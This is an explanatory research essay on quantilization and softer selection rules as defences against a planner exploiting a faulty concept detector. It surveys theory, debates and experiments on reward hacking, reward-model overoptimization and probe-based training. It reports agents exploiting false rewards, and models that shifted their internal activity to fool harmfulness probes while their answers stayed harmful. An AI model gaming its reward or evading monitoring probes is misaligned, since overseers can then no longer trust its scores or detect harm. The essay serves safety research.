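Vanessa Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, completed a method that limits amplification over a whole course of behavior while still using its step-by-step structure. The method applies to a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. The world is in one of several states, the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. The method has five parts:

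1. Designers supply a reference policy, such as what a person would do. It takes the place of the base distribution.
2. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty, which is never negative. The designers know only that the average penalty under the reference policy is at most 1.
3. For any policy π, let Z(π, s) be the share of time it spends in state s, with later moments counting for less.
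4. In the worst case, the whole penalty lies on the state where Z(π, s) has grown by the largest factor compared with the reference policy.
5. The agent therefore chooses the policy with the highest value of: average reward − η · (largest value of Z(π, s)/Z(reference, s)).

The ratio in the last step is an amplification of the time spent in a state, and η sets the weight of the penalty. If designers set η to the average amount by which the reward overrates states under the reference policy, the result is a lower bound on the policy's true value. In the running example, that average is 0.102, and the calculated penalty for always following the chain of ten thoughts would be about a billion points. No plan in the example scores more than 20, so the agent would not follow the chain.

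Finding such a policy is not much harder than ordinary optimization, because it reduces to a linear program, which efficient algorithms can solve. A world with 1,000 states and ten actions needs about 2,000 unknowns and 11,000 constraints. An earlier result gave a way to approximate the policy to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, and Kosoy then showed how to compute it exactly. If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the policy can depend on the current state alone. It will usually have to randomize, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do.

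The assumptions are a poor fit for a brain-like planner. The method penalizes individual states, so it misses harm that comes from a combination of harmless states, such as ten innocent errands that add up to a fraud. Designers could include a record of earlier steps in the state, but a record of ten thoughts with ten options each has 10¹⁰ possible values, too many even for an algorithm that is efficient in the number of states. The method also requires a finite world that the agent can fully observe, with known transition probabilities and a known reference policy. Byrnes's planner learns its world model as it goes and sees only a small part of the world. Kosoy left learning the probabilities and the reference policy, and handling hidden or continuous states, for later work.

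### When the planner learns from its own choices

Suppose the part of the planner that proposes plans learns by imitating the plans the planner selected. Those plans become the new base distribution, the quantilizer picks from the top tenth of that distribution (q = 0.1), and the process repeats. The table shows the results.

| Rounds of selection | Share of extreme plans | Average score | Average true value |
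|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.40 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.02 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1% | 5.15 | −5.05 |
| 3 | 10% | 6.50 | −95.5 |
| 4 | 100% | 20 | −1000 |

Each round stays within the cost bound, because it makes extreme plans at most ten times as common as in the round before. But four rounds with q = 0.1 are equivalent to a single choice with q = 0.0001, which in this example always selects an extreme plan. The first round triples the average true value, which gives designers a good reason to run a second. The second round hardly changes the average score, but it lowers the average true value below zero.

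Boltzmann selection compounds in the same way. Each round adds its β to the total, so ten rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at β = 1, which picks an extreme plan 99.96% of the time.

By contrast, a satisficer with a fixed threshold has the same distribution over plans after every round. If it accepts plans that score at least 5 and samples them by base probability, every plan in the second round's base distribution already passes, so extreme plans stay at 0.1%. This advantage of a fixed threshold appears only when the planner chooses more than once, and it disappears if the planner raises its threshold whenever satisfactory plans become easy to find, as Simon suggested people do.

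Engineers deliberately use the same loop as an optimizer. The *cross-entropy method* draws a batch of candidates from a distribution, keeps the highest-scoring fraction, fits a new distribution to those, and repeats. *Actor-Expert* (Lim, Joseph and colleagues, 2018) adapts the method for agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, as many robots do, and so can't check every action. Its Expert estimates an action's value, while its Actor proposes actions and gradually shifts its probability toward those the Expert rates near the top.

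In a toy problem where the true values had two peaks, the Actor reliably learned the best policy, while earlier methods that forced the estimates into a simple shape did poorly. The Actor also did at least as well as running a full cross-entropy search before every action, with less computation. The maximizing happens during training, and afterward the Actor only samples an action. This makes a planner harder to check, because a proposer that learned from a concept detector in this way could produce extreme plans without any visible search for them.

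The loop doesn't always get that far. Suppose the proposals follow a normal distribution, scores rise steadily in one direction, and each round fits a new normal distribution to the top tenth. The spread shrinks by about 59% each round, so the process stalls around three of the original standard deviations from where it started. Small batches can also stop it. If the planner draws only 1,000 plans in the first round, there is a 90% chance that none is extreme, and a proposer that could only repeat what it had seen would then never find an extreme plan. But people will want a planner that keeps producing new ideas, and the variety this requires also keeps the search going.

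### How valence can create the same loop

Nobody has to retrain a proposer for this to happen. In *temporal-difference learning*, a standard method in reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts the value of each situation toward the value of whatever comes next. Applied to thoughts, the rule is

new V(x) = V(x) + α · [r + γ · V(y) − V(x)]

where V is valence, y is the thought that follows x, and r is any reward received on the way. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ discounts what comes later.

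Suppose the thought "look for an unusual way to do this" has a valence of 1 and leads to an extreme plan with a valence of 20. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and no other reward, the thought's valence rises to 2.7 after one repetition, 4.2 after two and 5.6 after three. The thought then outranks a good plan with a valence of 5. The planner becomes more likely to keep the thought and reach the extreme plan again, which raises the thought's valence further.

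Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to need something like this, because no real agent can work out every useful step from scratch. The habit of keeping a to-do list, for instance, would pick up valence from the goals it serves. He thinks a habit would end up with less valence than its goal, just as the thought in the example can't rise above 18. But he accepts that an AI might one day pursue its habits at the goal's expense.

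Designers could prevent the loop by drawing every proposal from a fixed base distribution, such as a record of human plans. The cap on amplification would then hold for every choice, but the planner would never get better at generating proposals.

### Training a network to quantilize

A separate program can quantilize a network's proposals by sampling and ranking them. Training the network itself to behave like a quantilizer is an open problem, partly because quantilization is a property of the whole distribution of plans, while a reward normally goes to one plan at a time. Suppose trainers give a reward of 1 for any plan in the top tenth of the original base distribution and 0 for any other. A network that produces the same extreme plan every time would earn the full reward, just as a quantilizer would.

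A KL penalty solves this in theory. With β = 10, the best possible policy gives 99.96% of its probability to the top tenth of plans, keeps those plans in their original proportions, and makes none of them more than ten times as likely. But real training only approximates the best policy, and the penalty barely changes when the probabilities of rare plans are wrong. If the network produced extreme plans 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, there would be ten times as many catastrophes, but the penalized reward would be only about 0.0014 lower. Trainers could easily mistake that difference for noise, because the reward runs from 0 to 1.

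### Maximizing steps inside a mild planner

The search may also have done most of the selecting before a mild rule makes the final choice. Yudkowsky worried that one maximizing step could steer a satisficer. He expects edge instantiation to persist despite simple patches because many stages of thinking rank options and pass on the top ones.

Suppose the planner generates 10,000 raw ideas in the background and proposes only the highest-scoring one. Extreme plans come up on average once in 10,000 draws, so the batch has a 63% chance of containing at least one, which the planner then proposes. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 choosing among such proposals always picks an extreme plan, and even a planner that chose a proposal at random would pick one 63% of the time. Someone who examined only the quantilizer's choice would find nothing alarming, because that step makes extreme plans just 1.6 times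 as common as they were among the proposals.

The hidden stage need not involve the detector. A routine that minimizes its use of disk space, as in Yudkowsky's example, might favor plans with short descriptions, whatever their effects on the world. Arbital points out that, at many steps in thinking, taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random high-ranked one. Programmers who wrote every step by hand could choose the random version each time, but in a brain-like planner many of these steps would be learned, including which memories to recall and which part of a plan to attend to.

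Some maximizing steps are harmless. For example, a program can safely pick the shortest of 50 routes across town because people can look at all 50. The risk grows when the search covers options nobody has examined.

### Would a planner with values search for its own errors?

In two essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, Alex Turner argues that the problem comes from designs in which one part proposes plans, another part grades them, and the proposer's main or only aim is a high grade. Such a proposer has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a proposer of similar intelligence. He doesn't think the softer rules fix the problem. A plan drawn at random from those above a high threshold might still involve building a dangerous AI, and somebody has to supply a quantilizer's base distribution.

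He illustrates the argument with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about plans that she would *rate* as hard work. At first the son would work hard, but as he got smarter he would study how she rates plans. If she had a crush on the gym teacher, plans that involved the teacher might get slightly higher ratings, so the son would spend more time near the gym. Eventually he might find that scribbling strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at a certain angle gets a rating of 10 million, while hard work gets an 8 or a 9.

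Alternatively, she could make him care about working hard. In Turner's example, this boy's friends are talking about a video game on his first morning at school, and he predicts that listening will distract him in math class. Because he wants to work hard, he makes an excuse about a homework problem and walks away. He has evaluated a plan and acted on it without searching for the plan he would rate highest.

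This boy can still make mistakes. A reader suggested that he might learn some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that the boy could be fooled like this. The difference, Turner replied, is that the boy isn't *seeking* plans that fool him, and will try to avoid them if he is clever enough to know they exist.

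Turner's argument applies directly to a maximizing version of Byrnes's planner. One of Turner's examples is an agent that rates plans by how strongly they activate its learned concept of a diamond. If the agent searches all possible plans for the strongest activation, Turner expects it to make objects that activate the concept but aren't diamonds. So he and Byrnes agree about that case, but they disagree about how much changes when a planner simply has the concept as a value.

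Byrnes replied that Turner's objections are really to simple graders that never get updated, don't account for warning signs such as a plan seeming "sketchy", and have to score an enormous range of possible plans. He also thinks the conflict between proposer and grader remains when the AI values diamonds directly, because the AI may understand diamonds differently from its programmers. When their understandings differ, what the AI considers an excellent new way to make diamonds looks to the programmers like exploiting an edge case.

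After the two talked, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He added that he doesn't object to comparing five plans for a day with his brother and choosing the most fun one. He would object if his only goal in life were to find the plan that he would rate as the most fun. Byrnes later made a similar distinction. He said it is almost a tautology that people do what they feel motivated to do, but only a hedonist spends time working out how to make their own thoughts feel as good as possible. A planner that keeps or drops thoughts according to their valence fits the first description, but it need not be a hedonist.

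Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different objection, that the mother might fail to instill exactly the value she wants. Her son might come to value difficult work for its own sake, enroll in harder and harder courses, and get worse grades as a result. Likewise, if trainers mistook a picture of a diamond for a real one and rewarded the AI for it, the AI might learn to value pictures. Shah also argued that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because the process that generates them may already have applied strong selection.

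Shah also describes an AI that values diamonds and wants to make them more efficiently. It thinks of a process that uses less energy but leaves impurities, and has to decide whether the result still counts as a diamond. With a huge fleet of factories, even a 0.001% saving is worthwhile, so it keeps looking for more. It isn't trying to fool itself, but its search keeps turning up borderline cases of its diamond concept. Turner answered that an agent with values would want to avoid such errors, whereas one that wants high grades would welcome them. That answer works only for errors the agent can recognize. In Byrnes's example, humanity is replaced with an endless *Sims* game, which a planner might not see as an error if the game fits its concept of flourishing.

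Byrnes and Shah expect a planner that values human flourishing to find more plans that exploit its concept of flourishing as it searches more widely, whether or not it wants to avoid being fooled. In the running example, a planner that takes the best of ten proposals picks an extreme plan 0.1% of the time, and one that takes the best of 10,000 does so 63% of the time. Turner expects a reflective planner to avoid the parts of the search where such plans are common. If this reduced their share of proposals to one in a million, the best of 10,000 would be extreme only 1% of the time. So the dispute is partly about the base distribution, and nobody has measured how it changes as a planner becomes more capable.

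Turner argues that an agent's history of reinforcement shapes the plans it thinks of, which gives some reason for pessimism about one version of Byrnes's plan. An agent rewarded for producing diamonds will tend to have ideas about diamonds, while one rewarded for high grades will have learned tricks that work on the grader. If programmers base the AI's reward on the detector's output, every extreme plan that the detector scores highly would strengthen the habits of thought that led to it. Turner doesn't object to using a grader to instill values during training, so programmers might reduce this risk by removing the detector once the planner had learned to value flourishing. Byrnes has also described a version without this continuing reward, in which programmers edit the AI once to give its concept of human flourishing a very high valence. Either way, they would be relying on whatever the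 planner had actually come to value, which is the part Shah doubts.

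## What have experiments with these rules found?

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so each experiment replaces Byrnes's planner with something simpler. The table lists the substitutes.

| Experiment | Instead of a concept detector | Instead of plans | Instead of true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | A reward reading that is wrong on one square | Squares where the agent can stay | The correct reward for each square |
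| Games | A crude score, such as how far a robot leans forward | Ways of playing | The result the designer wanted |
| Robot arm | A simulator with planted errors | Short sequences of movements | The same simulator without the errors |
| Chatbots | A reward model trained on comparisons between answers | Answers | A larger reward model, or a known right answer |
| Probes | A small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity | Answers | Another model's judgment of the answers |

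Probes are the closest match, because a probe reads a concept that the model has already learned. None of these experiments includes an option nearly as harmful as the extreme plans in the running example.

### One square with a false reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) put three kinds of agent in a grid of 25 squares. At each step an agent moves or stays put, and receives the reward of the square it is on. One square gives a reward of 1 but is really worth 0. The grid also has one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9 each, and empty squares worth 0.1 each.

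The first agent uses Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error. It takes the action with the highest estimated value, but moves at random 10% of the time. The second also uses Q-learning but picks its actions by softmax. The third explores until it has visited every square, then picks a random square whose reported reward reaches a threshold and stays there. Everitt and colleagues call this agent a quantilizer, but it is also a satisficer that samples uniformly, because it accepts any square that meets the threshold.

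The table gives the average reported reward and then the average true reward, over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Agent | One goal square | Two goal squares | Four goal squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.009 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
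| Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |

Q-learning found the square with the false reward and stayed there. The quantilizing agent reported about as much reward, but far more of it was true reward, because the agent was as likely to settle on each goal square as on the false one. With four goal squares, it should settle on a goal four times in five and average 0.72 in true reward, which is close to the measured results.

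The same commitment explains why its results varied so much. In each run, the agent ends up on one square and stays there, earning either about 0.9 or nothing. With two or four goal squares, the standard deviation across runs was between 0.32 and 0.45. Q-learning's standard deviation was below 0.01 because it failed the same way every time.

The results with one goal square are harder to explain. All three thresholds accept the same two squares, so the agent should average 0.45 at each threshold. It averaged 0.378, 0.133 and 0.049, and chance can't explain the two lower averages over 100 runs. The agent must have departed from the simple rule somehow, so the results with more goal squares are better evidence.

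Softmax failed partly because it randomizes over the agent's next action rather than the state it ends up in. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent with many actions, one of which leads to a good state and the rest to a state with a false reward. Softmax over actions nearly always takes the agent to the state with the false reward, whereas choosing at random between the two states gets it to the good one half the time. But the gridworld experiment tested softmax at only one temperature, and it might have done better at another.

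The grid also favors uniform sampling, since false squares never outnumber goal squares. In the running example, uniform sampling fails because extreme plans outnumber good ones by 90 to 1. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee depends on similar conditions. If a fraction c of states has false rewards and high-reward states are common enough, the agent's average true reward falls short of the best possible by at most 1 − (1 − √c)². This bound is 0.06 when one state in a thousand has a false reward. They also prove that if any state's reward could be false in any way, no agent's worst-case result can be much better than the worst agent's.

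*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits a set of small gridworlds designed for safety research and finds that more capable agents, built on language models, also exploit imperfect rewards. It suggests that better exploration may not be enough to fix this.

### Imitating the best human games

The gridworld agent sampled uniformly, but quantilization is meant to start from something like human behavior. Carey tested that version in three games whose scores left out something the designer wanted.

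| Game | Score | True value | What the maximizer did | Human games recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Length of the run plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely | 380 |

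Carey made each quantilizer by ranking the human games by score, keeping the top fraction q, and training a neural network to imitate those games. The values of q ranged from 0.5 to 0.01, and Carey repeated the training with five random seeds. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the games and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score.

The quantilizers achieved a higher true value than the maximizer in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation, but larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than plain imitation, which therefore beat the maximizer by even more than they did. This supports the objection that most of quantilization's benefit comes from the base distribution.

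The pattern of results also doesn't match the theory. Quantilization did best in Hopper, where Taylor's guarantee doesn't apply. Only Video Pinball meets the conditions for that guarantee, because the hidden part of its true value can lower the total but never raise it.

Carey points out that the quantilizers had only a sample of human games, not the full base distribution, and that the networks only approximated the games they imitated. The top 1% of the pinball games is only about four games. In Hopper, the network also moved each joint by the *average* of its predicted movements instead of sampling one. If people sometimes push a joint forward and sometimes back, the average may be a movement nobody made, so the cap on amplification may not have held. The experiment therefore tests imitation of people's best games better than it tests strict quantilization.

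### Best-of-n and learned reward models

Language models allow larger experiments, because researchers can sample thousands of answers and score them all. The standard method comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). As Coste and colleagues describe it, a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges in comparing pairs of answers, and researchers train a smaller reward model on these comparisons. They then optimize answers against the smaller model and track the gold score.

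Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score rises at first and then falls. They measured how far the optimized model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted a curve for the change in gold score under each method:

- Best-of-n: d · (u − w · d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (u − w · log d)

Here u and w are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = u/(2w) and falls back to zero improvement at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve bends down more gradually because its loss depends on the logarithm of d. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

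Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot and up to 12,500 samples per question. In some runs they gave a quarter of the comparisons the wrong label, because human judges often disagree on about that share. They trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and scored each answer by the models' average score, their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

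Best-of-n with the two cautious scores showed no over-optimization, but the plain average still led to it when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

This somewhat supports Byrnes's idea of using several detectors. The five models disagreed enough on the exploited answers for caution to help, even though they had the same training data. But the gold model is also learned, so if it shares a mistake with all five small models, exploiting that mistake counts as success in the experiment.

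*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) avoids this problem by checking answers through execution. When a learned verifier picked the best of n answers, their true quality peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 at n = 2,048. With the execution check in its place, quality kept rising, to 0.83. Rare errors can easily produce a decline this sudden. An exploit that appears once in a thousand samples has a 40% chance of appearing among 512 samples and an 87% chance among 2,048. Someone who tested the verifier only up to a few hundred samples might conclude that choosing from more samples always improves quality.

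Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a competition between the upper tails of the scores for correct and incorrect answers. The answers with the heavier tail dominate at the highest scores, so more samples help if those answers are correct and eventually hurt if they are incorrect. Their experiments with real reward models were consistent with this account. They also propose a test that uses the scores to estimate when further sampling may become harmful.

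### Does softer or more cautious selection help?

Capping the number of samples, n, limits amplification of the verifier's errors, but Huang and colleagues describe the cap as a weak form of control, because an n large enough to include good answers can also include bad ones that the verifier scores highly. Researchers have therefore tried changing how the planner picks among its samples.

*From Curiosity to Caution* trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then penalizes unusual answers in proportion to how badly the network predicts their features. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while accuracy under the cautious method kept improving. Khalaf and colleagues found that tuning the strength of selection also beat ordinary best-of-n, with little extra computation.

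The experiment most like planning is the robot study *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. For each decision, a verifier simulates up to 75 proposed sequences of movements, scores them for safety and progress, and chooses one. The researchers planted one of three errors in the verifier's simulator. One error shifted objects about 10 centimeters from their true positions, and the other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The researchers ran 60 tasks ten times each.

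On average, selection helped despite the errors. Raising the number of proposals from 1 to 75 increased safe completion of the tasks from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. But in one group of tasks involving simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% between 30 and 75 proposals, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked these tasks because they showed the effect strongly, so these tasks aren't typical.

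With 75 proposals, applying the Boltzmann formula instead of taking the top score had these effects:

| Error in the verifier | Best β tried | Safe completion, top score → Boltzmann | Violations, top score → Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Wrong object positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

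At β = 0.5, most of the benefit of selection disappeared. The gains in the table are modest, and luck may account for part of them, because the table shows the best of four values of β and, with 600 episodes per setting, the 90% interval around each completion rate is about ±3.4 percentage points. The best value also varied with the verifier's error, which someone using a real verifier wouldn't know.

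The researchers also tested a threshold on safety. The planner discarded every proposal that the verifier predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining one with the most progress. When the object positions contained errors, the number of chosen actions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75 proposals, because maximizing after the threshold favored unsafe actions that the threshold had missed. Byrnes has suggested a similar combination, in which a plan must pass several safety thresholds before the planner adds up its scores.

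A softer rule can still perform well when the score is good. Matrenok and colleagues tested their rank-based softmax, a close relative of quantilization, on language models with about 8 billion parameters. It raised the average share of tests passed on a set of programming problems from 20.9% to 32.7%, while a popular method that learns from pairs of answers reached 30.2%. The score was also the share of tests passed, so the experiment shows that using ranks can be practical, but not that it protects against errors like those of a concept detector.

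### Five outputs, two faulty scores

The September 2026 study *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares selection rules by exact calculation, so sampling noise can't affect the result. These are the full numbers for its five-output example:

| Output | Base probability | True value | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
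| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first score overrates the rare outputs d and e, and the second overrates the common output a.

With the first score, the average under best-of-n rises and falls much as it does under Boltzmann selection. It climbs from the base average of 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls toward 0.10 as best-of-n concentrates on e. The study also includes a restricted search, a simplified model of editing a chatbot's prompt, which can shift probability only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Its average ends at 0.60 because it can't put nearly all the probability on e.

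The restriction gives no protection with the second score. The same search moves toward a, and its true value falls to about 0.04 while its average score rises to 0.87. A search that stays close to the base can still do badly if the error is also close to the base.

The study does not include a quantilizer, but its results can be calculated from the study's numbers. With q = 0.2, a quantilizer using the first score accepts c, d and e and has an average true value of 0.79, higher than any of the other rules. With the second score, it picks only a and gets 0. It gets 0 for every q up to 0.5, because a has half the base probability and doubling that makes it certain. The cap on amplification protects against rare errors, but designers have to find common ones by testing the detector on samples from the base distribution.

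The study also mentions a real search over text, in which an automated change to a prompt raised a judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favored. The system did not become more precise at identifying defects.

### Probes as rewards

Reward models score finished text, whereas a concept detector would score a plan from the planner's internal representation of it, much as a probe uses a language model's internal representations. Several groups have trained language models using the output of such probes, but a probe may no longer detect the intended concept after this training.

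The most encouraging result comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. The researchers trained probes to recognize when Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google language model, had successfully corrected or retracted a false claim. They then trained Gemma for 360 steps, using as a reward the output of the probes, which read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.

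The full system, which also flags suspicious claims and picks the best of 32 proposed corrections, reduced false claims by 58%. Most of that reduction came from inserting corrections into the text while the model was still writing. The trained model alone made 10% fewer false claims. It made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not improve by saying less.

Prasad and colleagues also used the probes for best-of-n without training. Results kept improving up to n = 256, where the probes beat the model's own written ratings by nearly 15 percentage points. After training, the probes picked equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. Training therefore appears not to have changed what the probes measure, although the researchers warn that more optimization might. Gemini, another Google model, supplied both the labels for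 the probes and the final grades, so the experiment could miss mistakes that Gemini makes consistently.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found the opposite when it used fixed harmfulness probes as a penalty in training models that complied with harmful requests. The models quickly learned to shift their internal activity to the probes' "harmless" side while their answers stayed harmful. Using 16 nonlinear probes instead of one simple probe barely helped, but refitting the probes after every training step reduced harmful answers.

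Even then, the models often satisfied the probes in an odd way. They rarely refused a request and often reinterpreted it instead. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This answer is harmless, but it shows that training on a concept can produce behavior its designers would not have described in advance.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the two results differ. A training penalty based on a probe can make low-scoring answers more common, or it can change the model's internal activity so that the same answer gets a different score. The second happens directly only if the training algorithm passes gradients, the signals it uses to adjust the network's connections, back through the probe. The models that evaded fixed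 probes had been trained this way, whereas Prasad and colleagues' probes read a frozen copy that training couldn't alter.

In Fel and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, adding a penalty based on the score of a probe that detects cheating reduced cheating. When gradients passed through the probe's score, the original probe became much less reliable, but a newly fitted one could still detect the concept. Without those gradients, the original probe remained largely reliable. For harmfulness, applying the probes to a frozen copy of the starting model worked better than continually refitting them.

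Byrnes's plan doesn't require gradients to pass through the detector, so the more favorable results are the better comparison. But the AI's world model would keep learning, and the detector would have to read it as it changed. Programmers could have the detector read a frozen copy of the world model instead, but the copy would lack any concept the AI learned later.

Some training also changes how a model represents a concept without being aimed at the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that reinforcement learning can rotate the direction in which the model represents a concept, even though a refitted probe stays just as accurate. A detector frozen before training would then partly measure the wrong thing. The paper also cites evidence that after reinforcement learning on programming tasks, refitted probes still worked for cheating in code but did much worse for deception in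 general. This is a concern for a detector of "human flourishing", because that concept is broader than either.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used a probe fairly mildly. They sampled five answers to each prompt and trained a small model to prefer the answer that a toxicity probe rated least toxic over the one it rated most toxic. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%. After training, the probe still ranked a toxic answer above a nontoxic one about 98% of the time. When they instead passed gradients through a probe while training on toxic comments, 35% of answers were toxic, compared with 38% without the probe. The two tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, and they ran each experiment only once.

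A probe can also still detect its concept and yet be a poor guide for choosing between outputs. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) used a probe to reward a model for generating tasks of a useful difficulty. It found that accuracy on held-out examples was not enough, because an accurate probe could still give almost the same reward to everything the model produced. A detector trained on videos might likewise separate flourishing from misery but give the planner's own proposals nearly equal scores, so small errors would determine which plan ranked highest.

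These studies provide little evidence on whether milder selection helps with probes. They mostly vary how training uses the probe rather than the rule for choosing among scored answers. Prasad and colleagues did vary the strength of selection, but their results never got worse as it increased, so there was no damage for a milder rule to prevent.

### Claims still without a test

The best-supported claim is that when the score is faulty, a soft rule, which does not always take the top-scoring option, can do better than one that does. The gridworld experiment supports this for uniform sampling above a threshold, and the robot arm experiment supports it more weakly for Boltzmann selection among a limited number of proposals. Carey's games support it for quantilization, though much of the benefit came from imitation. It is less clear that a soft rule reliably does better than sampling from its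 own base distribution, since quantilization did not in two of the three games.

The cap on a quantilizer's amplification is a theorem, so it doesn't need testing. Experiments are still needed to measure how rare extreme plans are in a realistic base distribution, but these are far too small for that. Even 600 robot episodes without a disaster would rule out only disaster rates above 0.5%, which is 50 times the rate of extreme plans in the running example's base distribution.

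None of these agents could build another agent to do its work, so the experiments don't test Armstrong's claim about satisficers or MIRI's reply about quantilizers. They also don't test a quantilizer that uses a probe for a broad concept to choose among long plans, the closest available approximation to Byrnes's planner. Researchers could run a small version of this test with existing language models by planting a few harmful plans that the probe overrates and counting how often each rule picks them.
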